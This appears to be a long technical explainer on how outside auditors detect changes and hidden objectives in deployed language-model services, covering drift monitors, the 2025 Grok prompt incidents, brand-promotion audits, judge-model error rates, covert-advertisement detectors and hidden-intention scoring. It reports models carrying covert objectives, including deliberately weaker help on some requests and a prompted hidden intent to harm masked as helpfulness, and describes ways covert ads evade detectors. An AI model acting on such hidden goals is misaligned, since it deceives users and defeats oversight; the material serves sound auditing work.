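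For the benchmark, the researchers used only three answers to each of five prompts and a more gradual measure. They halved the sum of the absolute differences between the old and new token shares, then averaged the result over the prompts. If a 50–50 split between two tokens collapses to one of them, the distance is 0.5.

On an extended version of TinyChange with nine models, B3IT reached an overall AUC of 0.9 with hourly checks costing $2.20 a year. Its AUC for detecting a single fine-tuning step was 0.87. The best earlier black-box method, the kernel test run at temperature zero, reached only 0.61 at the same price and needed $67 a year, about 30 times as much, to reach 0.88.

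The researchers also looked for border inputs on 131 commercial endpoints, covering 78 models from 34 providers. They found at least one on 73% of the endpoints after trying 1,000 prompts on each. With 2,000 prompts and extra queries for reasoning models, the share rose to 78%.

This coverage may not extend to the services that matter most for an audit. The sample left out expensive endpoints and those that counted a single letter as more than 10 input tokens. The second rule keeps costs down, but it excludes any service that adds a long hidden prompt and counts it as input tokens. B3IT also failed on two endpoints that hid the model's reasoning, because the auditor could not see the first token the model produced.

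### Running the checks for months

Checking a model every hour means running 8,760 tests a year. If each test has a 5% false-alarm rate, an auditor would get about 440 false alarms from a service that never changed. Long-running monitors therefore need a much stricter rule, or one that accumulates evidence over time.

Chauvin and colleagues tracked 189 endpoints hourly for more than four months. They compared each 24-hour window of log-probabilities with the one before it and used a strict rule, reporting a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, which customers might expect to be more stable. When the researchers asked providers about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks didn't reply, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give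 details.

A B3IT trial checked 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matched an entry in Together AI's public changelog, which said the company had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a larger one. The other seven have no confirmed explanation, although Chauvin and colleagues suspect that two were also model swaps.

Border inputs that work for one model seldom work for another, so after a model swap the auditor has to search for new ones. Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026) avoid this search in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* by using the same prompts for every service. Their system, Stability Monitor, sends 800 short requests per check and turns the answers into embedding vectors. It then compares the vectors with a baseline, using a distance closely related to the kernel test's MMD.

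Stability Monitor accumulates evidence with e-values, which average at most 1 when the model hasn't changed. If the auditor combines them correctly, the total for an unchanged model has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, even if the auditor tests after every batch. In trials with planted changes, the monitor detected a new model, a new version, different serving software and quantization at the next check. It took 18 hourly checks to detect a cut in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6.

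### The 2025 changes to Grok

Three incidents at xAI show how quickly an edit to a system prompt can change a service. All three affected the version of Grok that answers users on the social network X.

The first, in February 2025, is the closest to an injected objective. Users found an instruction in Grok's system prompt to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Nolan (2025) reports in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* that xAI's cofounder Igor Babuschkin confirmed the change. He said an employee had made it without asking for approval, that Musk wasn't involved, and that the company reverted it once users pointed it out. The edit clearly favored Musk and Trump, and xAI had not announced it, but users could find it because the company let them read the prompt.

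In May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. In a statement reprinted by VentureBeat, xAI blamed an unauthorised edit to the prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14. The edit bypassed the company's code review and directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI then began publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub.

In July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic replies and praised Hitler. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that a code update on July 7 had accidentally added old instructions to the prompt. One of them told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. The update was live for 16 hours.

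Log-probability tracking and B3IT could not have run on the affected product, because a bot that replies to public posts doesn't give its users log-probabilities or a temperature setting. Monitoring xAI's developer service would not have helped if that service did not use the bot's prompt. Chauvin and colleagues tracked 14 xAI endpoints and found one change, in Grok 4, but don't connect it to any of these incidents.

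Suppose instead that an auditor had hourly log-probability access to the bot's exact configuration. The February instruction would probably have shifted the log-probabilities for "x", even though "x" has nothing to do with Musk or misinformation, because the instruction would have preceded every message. The auditor would then have known roughly when the prompt changed, but not whom the change favoured, which users learned by reading the prompt.

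An alarm could have provided an independent check on the time xAI gave for the May edit. Users noticed the strange replies almost immediately, so an alarm would hardly have been needed to discover the problem.

The July update shows that a monitor can also be too slow. The update could have affected at most 16 of the 24 hourly samples in a window, which would have reduced the measured shift by at least a third. A daily check would have had a two-in-three chance of falling within those 16 hours. Even if it had, the B3IT trial would not have counted the update as a lasting change, because it required a shift to persist for four days.

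### From a date to an explanation

An alarm comes after the change that causes it. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) defines the alarm time as the first moment when a detection statistic exceeds a threshold:

τ = inf {t ≥ 1 : Wₜ > b}

Wₜ is the statistic after t observations and b is the threshold. Raising b reduces false alarms but delays detection. The auditor can often date the change more accurately afterwards. With two adjacent windows, for example, S should be largest when the boundary between them falls on the change, so the auditor can use its peak to date an abrupt edit to within an hour or two.

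The auditor can compare this date with changelogs, company statements or news of a commercial deal, but many alarms will have an ordinary explanation. After Stability Monitor reported a change at the hosting company Parasail, Parasail confirmed that it had switched hardware suppliers because a machine had failed. An auditor can learn little from an alarm if the service is so unstable that almost every check sets one off, as happened with one model hosted by DeepInfra. The same model never set off an alarm on its developer's own service.

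To find out what changed, the auditor has to compare full answers from before and after the alarm. The earlier version may no longer be available, so it makes sense to save answers to sensitive questions from the start. *Don't Change My View* (2025) applies a suitable test, Prompt Detective, to ideological steering. The test turns each set of answers into vectors, measures the similarity between the two averages and applies a permutation test to the result. A difference on questions about Musk but not on questions about cooking would suggest investigating how the model treats Musk.

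xAI's deliberate edits to Grok in July 2025 show how much this second step adds. The new instructions told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased, and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if it could support them, according to Fortune (2025). A monitor could have dated that edit. The New York Times put political questions to Grok again after the updates and found that by July 11 its answers had moved right on more than half of them, as The Decoder reports. Grok still leaned left on social topics such as abortion, so the shift was uneven.

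A provider can also hide an objective in an announced update. The alarm would then show only that the model had changed, which everyone already knew, and the auditor would have no particular reason to suspect the new version.

A monitor that looks for changes can't detect an objective that has been present since launch. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the model gave deliberately weaker help with some requests about building advanced AI, without telling the user. The article *Behold Mythos!* notes that the system card (the document published with the model) disclosed this limit, so the objective was not fully hidden. But a monitor started on launch day would have treated the weaker help as normal.

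*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Anthropic reversed course on the limits after developers accused it of "secret sabotage". A monitor that tests the model with the prompt "x" might not have detected even that reversal, because the limit applied only to certain requests and "x" is not one of them.

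## Testing for a suspected goal such as promoting a brand

General difference tests can show that a model's answers have changed, but not who benefits from the change. An auditor who suspects that a model promotes a particular brand can test whether it favours that brand more than the reference model does. In this test, called a promotion audit, the auditor asks both models the kinds of questions customers ask and scores how much the answers favour the brand, using a measure chosen before seeing any answers.

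Suppose the maker of Velda, a fictional running-shoe brand, has signed a partnership with a chatbot company, and some users suspect that the chatbot now promotes Velda. The chatbot runs on an open-weight model, so the auditor can use the published weights as the reference.

### Fixing the plan and writing the questions

An auditor might hypothesize that when people ask about running shoes, the audited model names Velda more often than the reference model does. Before sending any prompts, the auditor writes down this hypothesis, the questions, the scoring rules, the number of answers and the statistical test. Otherwise the auditor could too easily look at several brands and measures and report whichever looks worst. Publishing a cryptographic hash of the plan (a short code computed from the file) lets the auditor prove later that the plan did not change, without warning the provider.

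The test questions should sound like ones real customers would ask. *Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles* (Heineking, Pertsch and colleagues, 2026) used a dataset of 9,062 queries, most of them built from keywords that many advertisers compete for. One query is "What are good last minute travel deals?" The same approach would work for shoes. It also makes sense to add advice questions that don't ask for a product, such as how to avoid shin pain, because the model may mention the promoted brand anyway.

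The form of a question can also suppress the promotion. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) re-examined the sponsored recommendations that Wu and colleagues observed, and found that a user prompt of about 30 tokens suppresses them in 12 models. An auditor who always asks for a comparison table could therefore miss a promotion that ordinary users see.

### Measuring favour

A short program can check whether an answer names Velda, which is the simplest outcome, and whether Velda comes first. Praise is harder to score and usually requires a judge model or human readers. The auditor should also record when an answer leaves out the leading rivals, since a model can promote a brand by saying less about the others. The auditor could also check whether the model interrupts a purchase with a sponsored option, as GPT 5.1 did 94% of the time in tests by Wu and colleagues, and whether it conceals prices, as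 some models did in those tests.

Each outcome measure should cover all the answers, including those that don't mention the brand Velda. Suppose a hidden prompt makes the model mention Velda in answers where it barely fits. If these extra mentions are lukewarm, the average praise per mention could fall even though the model is promoting Velda more.

A brand swap separates the effect of a name from the merits of the product. The auditor describes two shoes, calls one Velda and the other Brooks, and asks which to buy. Then the auditor exchanges the names and asks again. A model that ignores names and picks the lighter shoe 80% of the time will pick "Velda" 80% of the time under one labelling and 20% under the other, which averages to 50%. If the reference model picks "Velda" 52% of the time on average and the audited model picks it 61% of the time, the name raises the audited model's average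 by nine points more than the reference model's. The auditor should also vary which shoe comes first, since models may favour a position.

Swaps need relatively few answers because the probability of choosing Velda starts near 50%, where a given reward changes it most. But the prompt names Velda, so a swap can't detect whether the model promotes the brand by bringing it up unprompted.

The audit also needs a control topic, because the provider may have tuned its chatbot to list more products per answer, which would make it name Velda more often along with everything else. Here the control is backpacks, which Velda doesn't make. The auditor picks a backpack brand that the reference model names about as often as it names Velda. The auditor then asks both models the same questions with the same settings, starting a new conversation for each question so that earlier answers can't affect later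 ones.

### A worked result

Suppose the auditor puts 2,000 different shoe questions and 2,000 backpack questions to each model, once each. These invented results are typical of a modest promotion:

| Outcome | Reference model | Audited model | Difference in points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names Velda | 100 (5.0%) | 146 (7.3%) | 2.3 (1.2 to 3.4) |
| Names Velda first | 40 (2.0%) | 66 (3.3%) | 1.3 (0.5 to 2.1) |
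| Praises Velda without a caveat | 30 (1.5%) | 38 (1.9%) | 0.4 (−0.2 to 1.0) |
| Leaves out the leading rival | 900 (45.0%) | 960 (48.0%) | 3.0 (0.9 to 5.1) |
| Control: names the backpack brand | 96 (4.8%) | 100 (5.0%) | 0.2 (−0.7 to 1.1) |

A 95% confidence interval comes from a method that captures the true difference in 95% of audits. Both models answered the same n questions, so only the questions on which they disagreed matter for the difference. Let b be the number of questions where only the audited model named Velda, and c the number where only the reference model did:

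difference = (b − c)/n

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

Here b is 86 and c is 40, and both models named Velda on another 60 questions. The difference is 0.023, or 2.3 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.0056. Extending 1.96 standard errors on either side gives an interval of 1.2 to 3.4 points. Treating the two sets of answers as unrelated would widen it to between 0.8 and 3.8 points.

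The mention rate was the main outcome specified in the plan, so only the other three Velda outcomes need correction for multiple tests. After correction with Holm's method, the results for first place and omitted rivals remain significant, but the result for praise does not.

Subtracting the control brand's rise from Velda's leaves 2.1 points, with an interval of 0.7 to 3.5, so a general increase in brand mentions is unlikely to explain the difference. The published weights can't explain it either, if the service runs them. It probably comes from something the provider added, but that could be an instruction to prefer shoes in stock locally, so the audit hasn't established why the difference favours Velda.

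### Testing while the answers come in

An auditor who fixes the number of questions at 2,000 has to ask all of them, even if the promotion is obvious after 300. Checking an ordinary test after every batch would raise the false-alarm rate. *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2025) proposes a sequential test that an auditor can check as often as they like without raising that rate. One intended user is a regulator who has certified a model and wants to confirm that the deployed version still behaves the same way.

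The test needs a behaviour score between 0 and 1 for every answer. Richter and colleagues mostly scored toxicity. For Velda, the score could be 1 if the answer names the brand and 0 if it doesn't. The test then treats the evidence as the winnings of a gambler who starts with a wealth of 1 and bets that the models differ. After each question, the wealth changes as follows:

new wealth = old wealth · [1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)] / exp(ε)

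Here b is the score of the reference model's answer and b′ is the score of the audited model's. The betting strategy φ is a small neural network that learns from earlier batches which scores distinguish the models. Its values stay between −½ and ½ so that the wealth can't become negative. The tolerance ε is zero if the auditor wants to detect any difference.

Suppose the network has learned to bet on Velda, with φ(1) = −0.2 and φ(0) = 0.2. If only the audited model names Velda, the wealth is multiplied by 1.4. If only the reference model names it, the wealth is multiplied by 0.6, and if both or neither name it, the wealth doesn't change. When the models are alike, gains and losses are equally likely, so the expected wealth stays at 1. No betting strategy can raise the expected wealth above 1 in that case, provided the auditor fixes each bet before seeing the next answers.

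The auditor reports a difference once the wealth reaches 1/α, where α is the permitted false-alarm rate, so a 5% rate gives a threshold of 20. The wealth is an e-value like those in Stability Monitor, and by Ville's inequality the false-alarm rate stays within 5% no matter how long the test runs. In the worked example, 86 gains and 40 losses would raise the wealth from 1 to about 4,900, and it would typically pass 20 after about 700 questions. A real network would need more questions because it first has to learn the bet.

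To allow for harmless differences, the test divides the wealth by exp(ε) after every question. This shrinks the wealth slightly, so it can grow only if the difference between the models is large enough. Richter and colleagues measure that difference as the largest average φ(b) − φ(b′) that any permitted network could achieve. For a score of 0 or 1, this is at most the gap between the two rates, which is 0.023 for Velda.

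With a tolerance of 0.005, the test would probably never detect this promotion, although the tolerance is well below that gap. Even with the best bet, the logarithm of the wealth grows by only 0.0043 per question, less than the 0.005 that the tolerance subtracts. The test would still protect against false alarms, but an auditor who wants to detect small shifts needs a much smaller tolerance than the gap alone would suggest.

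### How the sequential test performed

Richter and colleagues removed the safety training from three small models (Llama 3, Gemma and Mistral), saving ten versions of each along the way. With zero tolerance and up to 2,000 answers, the test detected even the Llama versions closest to the original almost 80% of the time. It needed fewer answers for versions that had changed more.

The sequential test's false-alarm rate was 4.2% for the original Llama and zero for the other two models. Repeating a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test after every batch instead gave a rate of 8.3% for two of the three models. With only 24 runs of each test, 4.2% is one false alarm and 8.3% is two. The mathematical guarantee is a better reason to trust the sequential test than this comparison.

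The researchers then set the tolerance at 0.0038, the distance produced by changing only the sampling settings, and tested five versions of Llama that they had fine-tuned on ordinary tasks such as translation and mathematics. With up to 4,000 answers, the test detected all five versions every time. The most toxic version had been trained to describe computer code, detect stereotypes and alter sentences, and it was more toxic than a Llama model deliberately tuned to refuse less. A toxicity audit alone could not have shown that this change was unintended.

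Another experiment used translation scores and set the tolerance at the difference made by adding worked examples to the prompt. The test distinguished Llama 3 8B from the multilingual model Aya 23 8B in nearly all runs after 100 answers. With larger versions of both models, it found no difference in up to 600 answers, although Aya's average score was about 55% higher. Adding examples had improved the large Llama model's score by almost as much, so the tolerance was too large for the test to detect Aya's advantage. Someone auditing a model for brand promotion could make the same mistake by basing the tolerance on a harmless change that greatly alters the model's recommendations.

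Most of these changes were much larger than a two-point rise in mentions. The test also isn't designed for behaviour that appears only in isolated circumstances. It tolerates some random error in the scores. Adding noise to the toxicity scores meant that detection took more answers, but it eventually reached the same rate. Errors that affect one model more than the other are a more serious problem, especially when a judge model produces the scores.

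### How often judge models are wrong

Srivastav and colleagues measured how well judge models recognise hidden agendas. They defined ten kinds of agenda, including commercial manipulation, political manipulation and false authority, and wrote 400 prompts for each. Two small models answered the prompts, and software induced the hidden agenda in about half the cases, so the researchers knew which answers were manipulative.

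The judges received either a description of the kind of manipulation to look for or only a general instruction to look for hidden intentions. In the table, the false-positive rate is the share of clean answers that the judge flagged, and the false-negative rate is the share of manipulative answers that it missed.

| Judge and material | Told the category: false positives / false negatives | Not told: false positives / false negatives |
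|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, average of all ten kinds | 10% / 12% | 19% / 20% |
| GPT-4.1, commercial manipulation | 13% / 32% | 32% / 3.5% |
| GPT-5.4, commercial manipulation | 17.5% / 51% | 26.5% / 13.5% |
| Claude Opus 4, commercial manipulation | 14.5% / 17.5% | 83% / 0% |

On average, GPT-4.1 did better when it was given a description of the category to look for. But for commercial manipulation, it missed 32% of cases with the description and 3.5% without it, perhaps because the description narrowed what it counted as manipulation. GPT-5.4 missed half the cases with the description, so a newer judge is not necessarily better. Without the description, Claude Opus 4 caught every case but also flagged most of the clean answers. All these judges are older than the best models of late 2026, so auditors should measure the error rates of whichever judge they use.

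The manipulation in this experiment was also overt and confined to single answers. A provider who wanted to hide a promotion would make it subtler, and a judge would probably miss more of it.

### Why most flags are wrong

Even a fairly accurate judge produces mostly false flags when manipulation is rare. Suppose 1% of answers are manipulative and the judge has the same average error rates as GPT-4.1 does when it is told the category. Out of 10,000 answers, 100 are manipulative and the judge flags 88 of them. It also flags 10% of the 9,900 clean answers, or 990. So only 88 of the 1,078 flags, or about 8%, are correct.

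Bayes' rule gives this result for any prevalence π, meaning the share of answers that are manipulative:

share of flags that are right = TPR · π / [TPR · π + FPR · (1 − π)]

FPR is the false-positive rate, and TPR is the true-positive rate, or one minus the false-negative rate. When GPT-4.1 isn't told the category, its average error rates imply that only 4% of its flags would be right at the same prevalence. Its error rates for commercial manipulation give 5% when it is told the category and 3% when it isn't. For half the flags to be right at a TPR of 88%, the FPR would have to be below 0.9%. An auditor therefore can't treat flagged answers as proven cases.

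### Comparing flag rates between two models

Comparing the two models' flag rates avoids much of this problem, because the judge also raises false flags on the reference model. If a share π of a model's answers is manipulative, its flag rate is:

flag rate = FPR + π · (TPR − FPR)

Let π₁ be the share for the audited model and π₀ the share for the reference model. If the judge has the same error rates on both, subtracting one flag rate from the other removes the FPR term:

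difference in flag rates = (π₁ − π₀) · (TPR − FPR)

GPT-4.1 has an average true positive rate (TPR) of 0.88 and an average false positive rate (FPR) of 0.10, so TPR − FPR is 0.78. If the reference model never manipulates and the audited model does so in 1% of answers, GPT-4.1 flags 10% of the reference model's answers and 10.78% of the audited model's. The auditor still doesn't know which flags are right, but the gap of 0.78 percentage points reflects a real difference between the models and has the right sign. Dividing the gap by TPR − FPR gives the true difference of one percentage point.

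The judge's errors still increase the number of answers the audit needs. Suppose the auditor wants to detect a rise in promotional answers from 5% to 7%. With perfect labels and separate random questions, 1,740 answers per model give 80% power. With GPT-4.1's average errors, the audit needs about 6,400 per model. With its errors on commercial manipulation when it is given the category, the factor falls to 0.55 and the audit needs about 14,000 per model. This is a good reason to simply count brand names wherever possible.

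The errors don't cancel if the judge treats the two models differently. The audited model may write longer or more enthusiastic answers that the judge wrongly flags as promotion. A judge may also be more lenient toward a model from its own developer. Suppose neither model manipulates anyone, but the false-positive rate is 10% for the reference and 11% for the audited model. The flag rates then differ by one percentage point, more than the 0.78 points that real manipulation in 1% of answers would produce.

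The judge's error rate also depends on the subject. When told the category, GPT-4.1 wrongly flagged none of the clean answers in the test for fabricated consensus but 34% of those in the test for unsafe computer code. Both models therefore need the same questions. Hiding the models' names and removing differences in formatting also help. The best check is to have people label a random sample of each model's answers, without knowing which model wrote them, and to calculate the judge's error rate for each model. Using control topics takes less work. If the judge also flags the audited model more often than the reference model on backpacks, the extra flags on shoes may be mistakes.

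### Detecting covert advertisements

Specialised advertisement detectors can be much more accurate than general judges. Heineking and colleagues trained seven such detectors on answers from search chatbots such as Microsoft Copilot and Perplexity. The dataset contains 30,731 answers without advertisements and 13,996 with advertisements inserted by language models.

The researchers then imagined an advertiser trying to evade these detectors. They had models rewrite the 1,904 test advertisements in four styles. An advertisement could be overt or covert, and it could appeal to reason or emotion. A covert, rational advertisement might mention a product as one option among several and give a factual reason for choosing it. The table shows the share of advertisements that four of the detectors found when newer models did the rewriting:

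| Detector | Original advertisements | Overt, emotional | Covert, rational |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT, labels each token | 99.8% | 99.9% | 98.9% |
| ModernBERT, classifies pairs of sentences | 97.7% | 99.2% | 80.8% |
| MiniLM, classifies pairs of sentences | 93.8% | 93.2% | 62.7% |
| Random forest, based on word lists | 91.4% | 71.1% | 43.0% |

Overt advertisements were significantly easier to detect in 26 of 28 comparisons, and emotional ones were easier to detect than rational ones in 20 of 28. The detectors most likely to run on a phone or laptop were the easiest to fool.

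The best detector wrongly flagged about 0.2% of the clean answers. At a prevalence of 1%, about 80% of its flags would be correct even for covert, rational advertisements, compared with 5% for GPT-4.1 looking for commercial manipulation. This comparison is rough because the two experiments used different material, but it shows why a low false-positive rate matters.

This accuracy may not carry over to a real injected objective. In the experiment, a model added an advertisement to a finished answer and left the rest unchanged, so the detector could look for a passage that seemed out of place. *AdSteer* (2026) describes a method that leaves fewer such traces. When a user asked for herbal supplements for bloating, the method placed the sponsored product in the list of recommendations, while an older method added a promotional sentence at the end. Heineking and colleagues themselves expect that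 detectors that look for self-contained passages may do worse if the provider spreads the promotion through the answer by changing token probabilities.

A detector can't tell from a single answer whether a brand mention is promotion if the reference model would also write the same text. When a provider raises mentions of a brand from 5% to 7%, five out of every seven mentions would have appeared anyway. If the extra mentions look just like the rest, any detector that flags mentions as promotion will be right only about 29% of the time. An auditor can still run the detector on both models' answers and compare how often it flags them, as with a judge.

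### What chatbot companies say about their advertisements

Companies that sell advertising in chatbots say that they keep it separate from the answers. OpenAI promises in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) and on its help page that advertisements do not influence answers. It matches advertisements to the conversation's topic, the user's past chats and the user's earlier interactions with advertisements. According to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026), Microsoft says that advertisements in Copilot appear below the ordinary answer. Copilot uses the whole conversation to choose advertisements and introduces them with an "ad voice" that explains how they relate to the conversation.

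This separation matters because models react to advertisements they can read. In the medical experiment Shryock describes, placing a labelled drug advertisement before the case made models choose the advertised drug more often. An auditor should therefore include follow-up questions, because an advertisement shown after one answer may become part of what the model reads before the next.

Outsiders have so far mostly measured who sees advertisements and how often. *ChatGPT shows adverts for a quarter of commercial search queries* (Kitson, 2026) reports on a study of 50,000 prompts in 20 categories by the marketing firm SE Ranking, in which ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode both showed advertisements on 25% to 30% of commercial queries. An academic audit with 91 simulated accounts found that ChatGPT was more likely to show advertisements to lower-income users, according to *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal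 who is seeing them* (Communicate Online). *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026), by three of the audit's researchers, also discusses who sees advertisements.

The closest figure on advertising's influence on answers comes from a marketing website. KampaignLab's *Ads Inside AI Assistants* (2026) reports that 88% of advertisers are not cited in the answer that accompanies their ad. Paying therefore doesn't guarantee a citation, but the figure isn't enough to tell whether paying helps, because nobody knows how many of these companies the answers would have cited without the ads. There appears to be no published comparison of ChatGPT's answers with and without advertising.

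OpenAI's rules make such a comparison possible. Advertisements appear on the Free and Go plans but not on the Plus, Pro, business or education plans. The plans without advertisements aren't ideal references because they may use a different model. But Free users can turn advertisements off in exchange for fewer daily messages, so an auditor could open many Free accounts and turn advertisements off in a randomly chosen half.

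In a first round of questions, the auditor would record which companies advertise on each question. In a second round, the auditor would ask the same questions from both groups of accounts and count how often the answers name those companies. Because ChatGPT can remember past chats, the analysis should use accounts rather than individual answers as its units. OpenAI says that advertisements are not allowed near sensitive subjects such as health, so health questions are a good control. If the two groups also differed on those questions, the cause would probably be something other than advertising.

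The audit would need many answers. If advertisements accompany a quarter of the answers and affect only those, the average shift is a quarter as large as it would be if they accompanied every answer, and detecting it takes about 16 times as many answers. Concentrating on questions that often attract advertisements would reduce the number needed. The auditor would also have to confirm that both groups get the same model, and the audit would not detect a preference for advertisers that OpenAI had built into every account.

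## Identifying the goal when nobody has named it

A promotion audit starts from a suspicion, for example that a chatbot favours one shoe brand. An auditor without a suspicion first has to draw a short list of hypotheses from thousands of answers, or millions of token probabilities, and then check them with a targeted audit.

### Describing the differences in words

The most direct way is to have a language model read both models' answers side by side and write down how they differ. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, tested a method of this kind, output-based model diffing, which needs only black-box access. It has four steps:

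1. Both models answer the same 1,000 real prompts from WildChat.
2. Gemini 2.5 Flash reads each pair of answers and lists the differences, for example that one answer is longer or more cautious.
3. An embedding model turns these remarks into vectors, and a clustering algorithm groups similar ones. The software first replaces the labels "Model A" and "Model B" with a placeholder, so that all remarks about length end up together, whichever model wrote the longer answer.
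4. Gemini sums up each cluster as one testable hypothesis, such as "provides short and concise answers". The software attributes the trait to the model that showed it more often, and drops the cluster if that model accounts for less than 65% of the remarks.

With so many remarks, some clusters will look lopsided by luck. Kempf and colleagues therefore checked every hypothesis on 500 new prompts. A judge model saw each new pair of answers in random order and picked the answer that fitted the hypothesis better, or neither. It did not know which model the hypothesis was about. This gives two numbers:

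frequency = pairs where the judge picked either answer / all pairs

accuracy = pairs where the judge picked the predicted model / pairs where it picked either answer

Guessing would give an accuracy of 50%. Combining a trait's frequency and accuracy into one score would hide what an auditor most needs to know, which is whether the trait is rare but reliable or common but weak. For example, a trait that appears in 10% of pairs and always points to the predicted model has a net lead of 10 points, but so does a trait that appears in every pair and points to the predicted model 55% of the time. The first trait looks much more like a narrow hidden goal.

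Kempf and colleagues compared this method with one that uses a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that breaks a language model's internal activations into often interpretable features. The features come from a separate open model, Llama 3.3 70B, rather than the audited model. Llama reads both sets of answers, and the software looks for features that are active in more of one model's answers than the other's. Gemini then turns these features into hypotheses. The researchers gave Llama the prompts as well as the answers, because the meaning of "Yes, you should do it" depends on whether the question was about helping a friend or hurting one.

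The two methods had similar accuracy and frequency, but the autoencoder's hypotheses were more literal. For example, the autoencoder's hypothesis was that a model uses more pipe and hyphen characters, while the other method's was that the model uses tables to organise information. The other method's descriptions are usually more useful to an auditor looking for a goal, and it is also simpler to run.

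### What the method found in three tests

In one test, the audited model was a small Qwen model that researchers had fine-tuned on risky financial advice, which also makes a model give harmful advice on other subjects. Both methods found the problem, along with much else:

| Hypothesis about the tuned model | Source | Accuracy | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice | Language model | 100% | 3.4% |
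| Gives potentially harmful advice as an overconfident, simple solution | Autoencoder | 96.5% | 17.2% |
| Gives much shorter answers | Language model | 94.2% | 82.6% |
| States false or unsupported facts | Language model | 71.3% | 39.1% |

A frequency of 3.4% is only 17 of the 500 pairs, but the judge picked the tuned model in all 17. Random picks would produce that result about once in 131,000 attempts, so the finding would survive a correction for dozens of hypotheses. An auditor who sorted the list by frequency could still easily overlook it, because it would appear far below the drop in average length from 496 tokens to 68, which neither harms nor benefits anyone.

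The next test used a Gemma model that another group had trained to assume that its user is a woman. Neither method detected this. They correctly found that the tuned model wrote shorter answers, repeated itself and made up facts, but these were side effects of the training. An auditor who relied on these findings would have concluded that the training had only made the model slightly worse.

Kempf and colleagues then looked for the reason. The planted assumption did appear when they asked the model what to wear to a wedding, so the training had worked. But only 57 of the 1,000 WildChat prompts were well suited to bringing it out. They drew 200 answers to each of the 57 from both models, and the judges found the assumption in fewer than 7% of answers from either, with no significant difference between the two. A larger check with 513 suitable prompts gave the same result. The behaviour was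 hardly present in the answers, so a better clustering algorithm would not have helped. The judge was also unreliable on this subject. It counted the phrase "especially for women" in packing advice for Morocco as an assumption about the user in one answer but not in a nearly identical one.

The last test involved a commercial model with no known planted behaviour. The researchers compared the stable version of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with a preview from September 2025 and found that the preview used more tables and mathematical notation, changes that Google had not documented. A simple text search confirmed that the share of answers with a table had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%, and the share with typeset equations from 5.2% to 11.1%. The language model's hypotheses were only 63% accurate on average in this test, so differences between two releases of a real product seem harder to identify than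 the effects of a crude fine-tune.

Kempf and colleagues also tried comparing the log-probabilities of the two Gemini versions. They looked for the positions in an answer where the models' next-token predictions differed most, and let both models continue from there. Most of the continuations differed in formatting, such as a heading in place of bold text.

A promotion that raises a brand from 5% to 7% of answers would probably escape output-based diffing even if all 1,000 prompts were about running shoes. Suppose Gemini noted every mention of the brand and the two models' answers were independent. The audited model alone would name the brand in about 67 pairs, and the reference model alone in about 47. The audited model's share of the remarks would be 59%, below the 65% cutoff, so the software would usually drop the cluster. Few ordinary WildChat prompts concern shoes, so with those no cluster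 would form. An auditor can lower the cutoff and choose prompts from areas where a provider has something to sell, then run a promotion audit on any brand that turns up.

### Scoring answers under rival descriptions

Some hidden intentions leave nothing in a model's answers that a reader could describe. Amram (2026), in *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions That Prompted Classifiers Miss*, created such a case with Olmo 3 7B, a small open model. A hidden prompt told the model that it secretly wanted to harm the user, but that it had no opportunity to do so here and should act helpful, harmless and honest. The model answered 300 everyday dilemmas, such as what to do about a cashier's mistake. Filters removed every answer that looked even slightly suspicious.

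Amram scored the remaining answers with a base model, which is a language model before the training that turns it into an assistant. The base model gets a short description of an assistant, then the question, and computes how probable the answer is as a continuation. It does this under two rival descriptions, A and B:

Λ(x) = ln P(x | description A, question) − ln P(x | description B, question)

In one example, a user complained about a group member who did little work. Description A was a secret wish to harm the user, and description B was a secret wish to become the user's closest friend. The answer from the model with the harmful prompt scored +0.7, so it was about twice as probable under A, while the one from the model with the friendly prompt scored −1.4, so it was about four times as probable under B. Both answers gave sensible advice about talking to the group, and Amram could not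 see an intention in either.

As with the likelihood ratios in the running-shoe example, the method combines the scores of many answers, here to different questions. These are the AUCs for telling secret harm from no hidden prompt, with 30 answers per decision (guessing gives 0.5):

| Who judged the answers | AUC |
|---|---|
| Olmo's base model, scoring under both descriptions | 0.94 |
| The base model of another family, Qwen, scoring the same way | 0.82 |
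| GPT-4.1, asked which prompt lay behind the answers | 0.48 |
| The Olmo model that wrote the answers, asked the same | 0.36 |

The method needs only text from the audited model, because an open base model does the scoring. An outsider could therefore try it on a closed service, which is true of few methods for finding subtle intentions. The result for Qwen also matters here, because an outsider would rarely have the service's own base model.

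The method can only choose among descriptions that the auditor has written. With six candidates, Amram identified the right one from 30 answers 56% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing. A vaguer description doesn't solve the problem. The description of an assistant with an unspecified hidden intention separated the secretly harmful model from the unprompted one with an AUC of 0.95. But it reached 1.00 on a model whose prompt told it to love owls and let this show, which is not a hidden intention. The vague description mostly detects the presence of a prompt, and most commercial chatbots have one.

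The method ranks candidates, so one always comes first, even when none is true. An auditor should therefore score the reference model's answers to the same questions and compare the two models' scores. Amram found that the scores overstate the evidence, and that the only reliable way to calibrate them was to sample the audited model itself under each hypothesis.

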